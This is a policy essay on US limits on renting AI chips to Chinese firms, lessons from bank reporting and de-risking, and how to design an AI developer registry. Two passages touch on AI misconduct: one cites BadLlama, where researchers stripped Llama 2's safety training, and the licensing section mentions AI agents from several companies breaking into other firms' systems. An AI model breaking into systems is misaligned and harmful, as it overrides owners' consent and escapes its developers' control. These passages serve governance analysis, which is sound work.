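Since 2022 the United States has limited exports of its best chips to China, fearing that China's armed forces would use them for weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks. A chip rented abroad can do the same computing as one in a Chinese data centre, so controls on shipments alone leave much of the danger in place. The rental market was large. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation there and in the United States, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across the region, and that renting computing to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had been legal. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) suggests that the companies expect the US curbs to hurt them.

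The low threshold can also be defended on the grounds that a hostile military may not need a frontier model, since a smaller one trained for hacking or weapons design could do serious harm. Even when a check stops nobody, it leaves a record of who rented what, which investigators would want after an attack. Mistakenly approving a customer could also help an enemy in a war, which is worse than the delay and expense that a mistaken refusal usually causes.

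Egan and Heim accepted much of this in 2023, but advised against a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They thought a ban would shrink the American share of the cloud market while China built its own chips or found other suppliers, and that the government could use monitoring to find which customers were worth stopping. The November rule is stricter than their plan, but it still lets customers use computing below the threshold and lets the Bureau grant licences above it. Whether the rule amounts to a ban above the threshold depends on how many licences the Bureau grants, and there is no licensing record yet.

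American policy has also been inconsistent. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the Bureau changed its guidelines for selling certain chips directly to China, from refusing licences to judging each case, partly on the exporter's customer checks. If a Chinese company can buy some of these chips under licence, the case for restricting its rental of the same chips is weaker.

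### The first reactions

China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule (Stanciuc (2026), *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and would not condone companies using Singapore to get round other countries' export controls. Malaysia is preparing an advisory for data centre operators (Tan (2026), *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Malaysia was already considering a law on data centres and their chips, and a former deputy trade minister expects demand for AI computing in the region to fall (박 (2026), *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*).

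Lenders reacted fastest. Faisal, summarising a Bloomberg report, says that four loans worth $7.8 billion to data centre companies with Chinese customers face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The largest, for $6.6 billion, would pay for Malaysian sites whose clients include ByteDance. Banks added a clause that makes the borrower responsible for obeying American export rules and could let the banks declare a default. Nobody has reported a cancelled deal, and some of the delay may end once lenders understand the rule. But one borrower serves Alibaba "and other customers", and those other customers may wait longer for computing that no government objects to.

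### Banks and the $10,000 report

Banks have the longest experience of checking customers for the government. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, an American bank must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the rule between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Regulators then fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and both reporting and customers' efforts to avoid it rose sharply.

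Congress never adjusted the threshold for inflation, so it now covers many ordinary cash businesses. It would have had to exceed $70,000 by 2023 to keep its 1972 value. Banks and other firms filed 20.8 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had looked at only about 5% of those filed over the previous decade.

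Since 1996 banks have also had to report transactions that look suspicious, which takes judgement. They can be fined heavily for missing a money launderer but face almost no fine for reporting an innocent customer. The economist Előd Takáts worked out the consequences in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, banks see which transactions look odd, the government investigates based on their reports, and higher fines push banks to report weaker suspicions.

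A made-up example shows how this can backfire. Suppose a bank sees 10,000 odd transactions, of which 100 are criminal. Of the 10,000, 100 look very odd, and 50 of those are criminal; 1,000 look fairly odd, and 30 are criminal; and 8,900 look only slightly odd, and 20 are criminal. Each report costs $50 to file, so the bank files when the chance of crime multiplied by the fine exceeds $50. Investigators have time for 200 cases and cannot tell the reports apart.

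| Fine for missing a criminal | Transactions reported | Criminals among them | Criminals investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $5,000 | 1,100 | 80 | About 15 |
| $50,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 2 |

In Takáts's model, the highest fine produces a complete set of reports and almost no arrests. He suggested lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks would report only strong suspicions. He found that American data fitted the model, since reports rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell.

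Banks filed about 62,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996. In the 2023 fiscal year, banks and other businesses filed 4.6 million, partly because more kinds of business now have to file. FinCEN, the Treasury unit that collects the reports, budgeted for 350 staff in 2024. To read them all, each would have to get through about 50 every working day. A 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, covered 19 banks that had filed 640,000 reports in a year. Investigators followed up about 4% of the typical bank's reports.

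The remaining reports may still be useful. An FBI agent who already has a suspect can search the database without calling the bank, and may find a valuable old report that nobody had read. The sheer number of reports does the most harm when officials hope to find new suspects in them. Even so, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes too far in calling customer checks in finance a success that computing can simply copy. The United Nations estimated in 2011 that governments seized well under 1% of laundered money, though that figure does not count the criminals whom the checks deterred. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial crime compliance cost American institutions $40.7 billion in 2022.

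A scheme limited to buyers of GPT-4-sized training runs would avoid most excessive reporting, because it would cover only a few dozen customers. The risk grows as the threshold falls, or if officials ask providers to report anything "suspicious" without defining the term.

### Banks that drop whole groups of customers

A bank can also protect itself by refusing customers. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled most money transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of the companies that sent them. Families who depended on relatives abroad, and who had not been accused of anything, had to find other ways to receive money.

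Other bank customers have had similar problems. In 2018, GAO estimated that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad had had trouble with banks, mostly delayed transfers and extra paperwork. About 6% had lost an account. Banks may have been right to close some of these accounts, but the figures don't show how many.

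The best before-and-after evidence comes from international payments. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found that after the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards publicly listed a country as a weak performer, the number of payments it received from other countries fell by up to 10%, while the number it sent did not change. Foreign banks had apparently become more cautious about the whole country, including its honest businesses.

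The Treasury concluded in 2023 that banks drop customers mainly because the accounts earn too little to justify the cost of customer checks. In the payoff model set out earlier, the decision-maker receives the whole benefit of the activity, but a bank receives only its profit on the account. It may therefore close an account that matters a great deal to the customer.

### Who would lose access to computing

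Cloud companies face the same calculation. Suppose that checking a customer's ownership costs $3,000 a year and that a provider earns a tenth of what the customer spends. Checking any customer that spends less than $30,000 a year then loses money. The provider will check a developer that spends $50 million, because it earns $5 million from that customer, but a small laboratory that spends $10,000 brings in only $1,000 and may have to go elsewhere.

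A high threshold should spare the laboratory, as Egan and Heim intended, but the November rule does so less reliably. A data centre can't know how much computing it provides to Chinese-owned companies until it has checked who owns its clients, and Garekar expects every data centre in Singapore to have to do this. Data centres would therefore have to check even small clients, although a licence is necessary only above the threshold.

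The rule does not cover foreign students, because it concerns companies and a student might rent only eight chips. A Chinese student at an American university would not have counted as foreign under the 2024 proposal, since the 2021 order treats anyone in the United States as an American person. But providers could still block students if they simplify their checks. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack, trying to comply with American sanctions on Iran, closed the accounts of people who had merely visited the country, including a doctoral student in Canada. It apologised and restored accounts. Computing providers that screen by passport or internet address to save money could make the same mistake, and students would have no sales representative to help them correct it.

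Start-ups in embargoed countries, which include Lebanon, Iraq and Haiti as well as China, are more exposed to being refused service. A Lebanese company may lawfully rent 100 H100s to build an Arabic medical chatbot, which uses only 13% of the threshold. But if a data centre must add that use to the use of its larger Chinese clients, the start-up leaves the data centre less capacity to sell them under the threshold, or may push the total over it. Refusing the start-up would be easier than applying to Washington for a licence.

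In Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil, the burden falls on local cloud companies, which need licences for their chips while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. Garekar calls this a "two-tier operating environment". A Brazilian start-up can still rent from an American company in Brazil, so it may lose little access, but it will have fewer suppliers. American officials may welcome this, since they can supervise American companies more easily.

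Nobody has yet measured any of these losses in computing, and the rule's design will make them hard to find. Banks report on the customers they keep, but nobody collects the names of those they turn away. Egan and Heim's plan would make providers record refusals above the threshold, to help investigators. Students and small laboratories would be refused below the threshold, so their refusals would not be recorded.

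## Designing an AI registry that avoids these failures

Researchers had designed two registry schemes before any American state required AI developers to register. Both would collect much more than the names, owners and contacts New York will ask for, and both would make it illegal for customers to use an unregistered model.

### Two proposals for registering models

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that governments know only what AI companies choose to disclose. They proposed that a secure office in a department such as Commerce or Energy keep a register of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then the leading model. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, without handing over the model or the data.

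Hadfield and colleagues present their registry as a step that comes before any licensing. Anyone who deployed or used an unregistered model would break the law, so customers would ask developers for proof of registration. Developers who gave deceptive or inadequate descriptions could lose their registration. Since nobody could legally use an unregistered model, losing registration would have the same effect as losing a licence, and an official who can call a description inadequate could threaten a developer with that loss.

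They also expected registration to separate scrupulous developers from the rest, who would then merit closer scrutiny. That works only if officials can find the developers who didn't register. Some of those developers will have lawfully stayed below the threshold or never heard of the requirement to register.

McKernon and colleagues, a team that included Hadfield, filled in the details a year later. A model would qualify if it met any one of four tests:

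- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it
- its developer trained it on at least 10^14 tokens, which are words or parts of words
- it uses at least 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while running
- its developer used at least 10^23 operations, and either trained it mainly on data about a high-risk field or someone has shown that it lowers the barrier to work in one

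The high-risk fields include nuclear technology, biological weapons and cyberattacks. The last test makes a numerical scheme vague again, because almost any good coding model makes some cyberattacks easier, and the test applies at a thousandth of the main compute threshold.

Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public and check the entry twice a year. They would report the model's size, compute, amount and types of training data, general design, hardware, security and any test results. To limit the paperwork, they could group models into families and file in full again only when a new version exceeded the family's best by about 20% on a measure such as size or compute. The public could look up whether a model was registered, but only approved officials could see the rest.

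The team says a registry should ask only for what the government needs, but its list is long by that standard and includes information a thief would want. The team warns against publishing the locations of hardware and the names of people with access to a model. California's donor forms show that confidential files can leak, and that a court may ask what officials used them for.

### Covering companies instead of models

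*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI companies, whichever models they build. Its main evidence is what happened after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and many people expected the next leading model to be much bigger than GPT-4. OpenAI instead released o1, which improved when it spent more computing on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and was almost certainly below the threshold.

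Training compute has also become harder to count. Developers used to spend about 99% of it on one long initial run, but by 2025 observers estimated that later stages used 10% to 20%, and it is less clear how to count those stages. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations on its main run, 10^25 repeating work after a crash, and another 10^25 generating artificial training data. The total is 8.5 × 10^25, 9.5 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26, depending on what counts. Two states with the same 10^26 threshold could disagree about whether the developer must register, and the developer would prefer the method that kept it off the register.

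Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to revise this threshold less often than one based on models. Officials would not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, because each company would report on all its work at regular intervals.

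A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already treats companies under common control as one, and that with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, such splitting would be obvious. Deciding what counts as AI spending looks harder. The FRONTIER Act text before the U.S. House of Representatives counts money spent on training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company treats it in its accounts. But if a company spends $1.5 billion on a data centre that both trains models and serves customers, it stays under the bill's $1 billion test by attributing 60% of that to training ($900 million) and exceeds it by attributing 70% ($1.05 billion).

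The more serious weakness is that a register of big spenders will miss dangerous abilities if they spread to many smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer to it. A register could cover developers that cross either a spending threshold or a compute threshold. This would catch both o1-mini's maker and a small company with one very large model, but the counting problems would remain for a few firms.

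### How wide to cast the register

A narrow register deters few people but mostly lists companies that everyone already knows. A lower threshold would show officials more of the field. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations, and possibly 126 more. Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models above 10^25 at about the same time.

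The extra entries would come from a different kind of registrant. At $2 an hour per chip, renting enough H100s to perform 10^26 operations at full speed would cost about $56 million, while 10^23 operations would cost about $56,000. A university laboratory or a determined group of volunteers could raise $56,000, and the evidence suggests that such groups are the easiest to deter.

An authority could collect some of the useful information in a broad register from public sources, as researchers at Epoch AI did for their lists. It could then require filings only from the few developers it would need to contact in an emergency.

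### A university group under two designs

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model it trained with 9.8 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold. A university group spends another 4 × 10^24 operations retraining it on medical texts in several languages and wants to publish the result. The chip time would cost about $2.2 million if the chips ran at full speed, and probably more than twice that in practice, so this is a large project with a public grant.

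The first design is a model register like the one McKernon and colleagues propose, which adds the compute from later training to that of the original run. The total for the group's model comes to 1.02 × 10^26, so the group must file. Much of the form covers the original company's work, including how many tokens it used, to within 5%. If the company never published that figure, the professor must guess or ask. The compute total need only be accurate to within 10%, so the group can't be sure that its model is over the threshold.

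The group could cut its retraining by more than half to get under the threshold. It could also publish a paper and withhold the weights, because the duty begins with public release. Neither choice would add anything to the register, and doctors would get a worse model in the first case and no model in the second.

The second design covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year. The university spends a tiny fraction of that, so the group publishes without filing. The drawback is that officials would not learn from the register whether the retraining had removed the model's safeguards. Safeguards can be removed cheaply. McKernon and colleagues cite BadLlama, an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's open Llama 2 model. But someone who removed safeguards to do harm would be unlikely to file under the first design either.

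A model register could exempt the group by adopting the one-third rule in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, which covers developers who modify a model only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Here that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly eight times what the group used. Even developers above the threshold have to document only their modification.

However, if the group does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission sets the group's threshold at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which the group has exceeded. If publishing the model counted as placing it on the European market, the group would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk, from which open-source developers are not exempt. The group's threshold would be ten times lower because the original company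 kept its compute secret. An authority could prevent this by publishing, for each large open model, how much retraining triggers a duty.

New York would treat the group differently depending on whether it is located in the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York exempts academic research and California does not. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the exemption as covering accredited colleges and universities, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits it to those "in New York State". A private university in Massachusetts with more than $500 million in revenue could therefore count as a large frontier developer if its model ran in New York and the law is read as adding the original training to the group's own.

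It would then have to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the Act. If that cost were $5 million and six developers split it equally, the university would owe about $833,000, more than a third of its minimum computing cost. Legislators almost certainly did not intend this. They could fix it by exempting academic research everywhere and adopting the one-third rule.

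### Who decides, and which way thresholds move

When companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, a wrong "no" often leaves no trace, as has happened under New York City's hiring law. A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument, but the developer still calculates whether it meets the threshold. The authority should therefore be able to demand an answer from any developer it suspects is covered, and to add a developer to the registry on its own initiative. The FARA Unit asked for the first of these powers but did not have it.

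The objection to letting officials designate developers is that they could target companies they dislike. Under European rules, a designated developer can ask for a review after six months if it has new reasons. That is slow for a scheme that imposes expensive duties, which ought to offer a hearing before designation. If the registry only listed names and addresses, a company wrongly added to it would lose very little while it appealed to a court.

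Thresholds are harder, because a register of the companies at the frontier needs a threshold that rises as they spend more, while a register of everyone whose model could do a particular kind of harm needs one that falls as training becomes more efficient. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 10^26 operations today would take between 2 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^23 in six years, or roughly $110,000 to $220,000 of chip time at today's prices. A register that kept lowering its threshold to cover a dangerous ability would therefore reach university laboratories within a decade.

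Legislators have to choose between these purposes before they can decide who should adjust the threshold. The July FRONTIER Act text lets officials raise thresholds but not lower them, which suits a list of frontier companies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust its threshold when technology changes. New York's office can recommend changes in a yearly report starting in January 2028.

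A power to raise or lower the registration threshold would help if nobody can predict whether the danger will grow or shrink. America's $10,000 bank reporting rule shows what happens when a threshold never changes. Critics of such a power can point to Russia, where officials and legislators widened the foreign-agent register for ten years. Legislators could guard against similar widening by making any reduction in the threshold lapse after two years unless they voted to keep it. They could also copy the 180 days' notice that the House text requires before an increase, and exempt training runs already under way. Developers would still face more uncertainty than under a fixed threshold.

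### A plain name and separate files

Lawmakers can easily choose a neutral name for a register. New York's term, "large frontier developer," implies no wrongdoing. By contrast, a Senate bill text from the Office of Sen. Blackburn contains a "foreign agent registration requirement" and a public registry for foreign AI developers. A French company that makes a chatbot could lose customers over that phrase, as Meduza lost advertisers, regardless of what its filing contained. Supporters might argue that buyers deserve to know when a model comes from abroad, and listing the country where each developer has its headquarters would give buyers that information.

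The public list needs only the developer's name and the date it filed. Contacts and owners belong in a restricted file, and technical information, if the law requires any, belongs in a third file with its own access rules. This costs more than a single database. It also gives journalists less information, and scrutiny by journalists and rivals may be part of what keeps lobbyists' filings accurate. California separately requires developers to publish safety documents, so outsiders can check a company's promises without seeing home addresses or hardware details.

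### Notice, with help for people who ask

A scheme that only requires notice should treat a complete form as filed when it arrives. Officials could then ask about doubtful answers without holding up the developer's work. However, a developer could release a dangerous model the day after filing.

The bill deals with imminent catastrophic risk through a separate power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed such a risk for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a final one, and would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Because this power is separate from the register, a model's suspension does not depend on whether its developer filed on time. But the power is useful only if officials learn of the danger in time, and a list of addresses will not ensure that.

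Developers who are unsure whether they must register need a quick answer. To get a Justice Department opinion on FARA, people must provide real names and contracts, which deters those with the most to fear. An AI authority could let developers describe a project anonymously and tell them within 30 days whether they must register. If it missed the deadline, they would not have to. A safe harbour could protect developers who followed a published method for counting compute but got a slightly wrong total.

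Everyone else who filed late could have 30 days to correct the problem without a penalty. In the payoff model, this removes most of the expected penalty for an honest mistake but keeps it for a hidden project. A company might use the 30 days to delay deliberately, so the law should allow the grace period only once and never for false information. The European Commission did something similar on a larger scale. For the first year of its rules on general-purpose models, it treated companies that had signed its code of practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

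Answering questions takes staff, and large companies may send dozens. An authority could charge companies above the spending threshold for each ruling and answer researchers' questions for free.

### Penalties and duties on customers

McKernon and colleagues suggest fining developers a share of their revenue or a daily sum. A flat fine that would ruin a small laboratory would be trivial to a very large company. A daily fine of 0.001% of yearly revenue would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue $500,000 a day, or about $183 million a year, and one with $500 million only $5,000 a day. Start-ups with no revenue would owe nothing, so the law would have to base their fines on AI spending instead.

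Higher penalties also frighten people the registration requirement doesn't cover, and they have led banks to protect themselves by filing unnecessary reports of suspicious payments. Unnecessary one-page registration forms would do less harm, because nobody has to investigate them. Still, the risk is a good reason to apply the proportional fine only to developers who ignore a written warning.

Requiring customers to check that a developer is registered could work better than any fine, because an unregistered developer would lose business immediately, without officials having to bring a case. Chinese apps must display the filing number of the model they use, which makes a missing filing easy to spot. The proposals by Hadfield and colleagues and by McKernon and colleagues both depend on this pressure, though the second would aim it mainly at businesses, after six to twelve months of public notice.

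A model may be missing from the register simply because the law doesn't cover it. Suppose a company that makes hospital software is choosing between a large developer's registered model and a university group's model that is exempt from registration. McKernon and colleagues would not require a check on models below the thresholds, but the company can't measure the model's compute to confirm that it is below them. Its lawyers will tell it to choose the registered one. Small developers would then have to register or lose customers, much as honest money-transfer companies had their accounts closed by banks.

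An authority could avoid this by publishing a short list of developers that had ignored a final warning, and barring businesses from signing new contracts with them. Customers would check whether a developer was on that list, not whether it was missing from the register. The list would not catch a developer the authority had never heard of, but a hospital would not have caught it either. New York does not involve customers in enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the state's law.

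### Looking for people who did not file

The FARA Unit had few staff to look for unregistered foreign agents, and the Government Accountability Office does not look for unregistered lobbyists. An AI registry needs staff whose job is to find unregistered developers. Six of them would cost $1.5 million a year if each cost $250,000. General taxes should pay for them, because a registration fee would reward companies that don't register.

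Even so small a team could find things that newspapers miss, because it would have access to records they lack, such as chip exporters' reports and, with the right law, cloud companies' bills. McKernon and colleagues also advise against contracting out the work, since the government would lose the chance to build its own expertise. New York has put its office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

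The team's first task would be to build its own list of developers from outside sources and compare it with the register. If the register covered many developers, the overlap would also allow a rough estimate of how many were on neither list, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the register has 40 developers, the outside list has 50, and 25 appear on both. Half of the outside list is registered, so the register probably contains about half of all developers, or 40 out of 80. The two lists together name 65 developers, leaving about 15 on neither. The true number is probably higher, because a developer that avoids the register is likely to be missing from public sources too. With only ten companies the method would be useless, and officials should telephone those missing from the register.

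Officials should also measure these things from the first year:

- how many models fall just below the threshold compared with just above it, using outside estimates of compute
- how far developers' own compute figures differ from cloud companies' bills
- how many filings came from developers the law did not cover
- how many people asked for a ruling and then dropped the project
- how often an official used a filing, and for what

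Clustering below the threshold suggests avoidance or under-reporting, and cloud bills would help distinguish the two. A rise in unnecessary filings would suggest fear or confusion. If nobody used the filings, the authority should collect less.

Measuring the chilling effect requires a survey before the registration duty begins. Officials could ask research groups and publishers of open models what they plan to release, then check a year later. Suppose the share of planned models that were released fell from 60% to 45% among projects near the threshold, and from 62% to 57% among much smaller ones. A five-point drop would probably have happened without the law, so the law might account for the other ten points near the threshold. Researchers would also need to ask why people had stopped, since some might have lost a grant.

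New York and Illinois are about to begin registration, so a baseline survey there would have to go out within weeks. The New York State Senate's text requires the office's yearly reports to cover incidents and recommended changes to the law, but not how many developers failed to file or how many projects people gave up.

A review date would force someone to read these results. The strongest version is an expiry date, which would end the duty after, say, five years unless the legislature renewed it. Companies might then put off complying, as many small businesses did with the register of company owners, and a deadlocked legislature might let a useful register lapse by accident. A compromise is to keep the list of names permanently and let the duty to file anything else expire. To renew that duty, officials would have to show how they had used the additional information.

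### No registry, or nothing short of a licence

Some critics would abolish the registry whatever its design. They can argue that the government learns nothing from a narrow one, because an official could collect the leading developers' telephone numbers in an afternoon, and that malicious developers will not file. They can also argue that a registry could lead to heavier regulation. McKernon and colleagues deny that theirs is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, pauses in development and mandatory off switches among the later measures it could support. These critics would have the government enforce existing laws against harmful acts and, at most, make large companies publish their safety policies, as California does without a registry.

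Much of this is right about today's frontier, where officials know nearly every company, but it is less convincing about newcomers. If dozens of developers cross the threshold by the end of the decade, some will be unfamiliar, and a voluntary telephone list will omit those who don't want to be on it. The fear that a register will expand into licensing is reasonable, but a legislature can pass licensing without one. A small register is inexpensive but may not achieve much, so the case for it depends on how many unfamiliar developers appear.

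Supporters of licensing think every version of registration achieves too little. When several companies' AI agents broke into other firms' systems, everyone knew who had built them, so a register would not have prevented the break-ins. Nobody can recall published weights, so notice of a dangerous open model may arrive too late to act. Governments require more than registration before a company can open a nuclear plant, and Ball and Ramakrishnan describe that kind of supervision, with continuous inspections and vetted staff, as the strictest form their company-based approach could take.

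McKernon and colleagues reply that licensing works where regulators know what to require, as with drugs, and that tests of AI safety are not yet good enough. Without a reliable test, an official would have to decide on instinct or trust. Wrongly approving a model would be more dangerous than wrongly refusing one if the approval persuaded customers that the model was safe. Advocates of licensing can answer that a regulator could start with requirements it already understands, such as protecting weights from theft, and that waiting for perfect tests means accepting the risks in the meantime.

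They disagree mostly about timing. If reliable tests arrive before models that could cause a catastrophe, a register is a sensible way to prepare for licensing, which would require a list of developers anyway. If the dangerous models come first, officials can use the register to find out whom to call, but they will need a separate power, such as the emergency orders in the House bill, to make the company stop.
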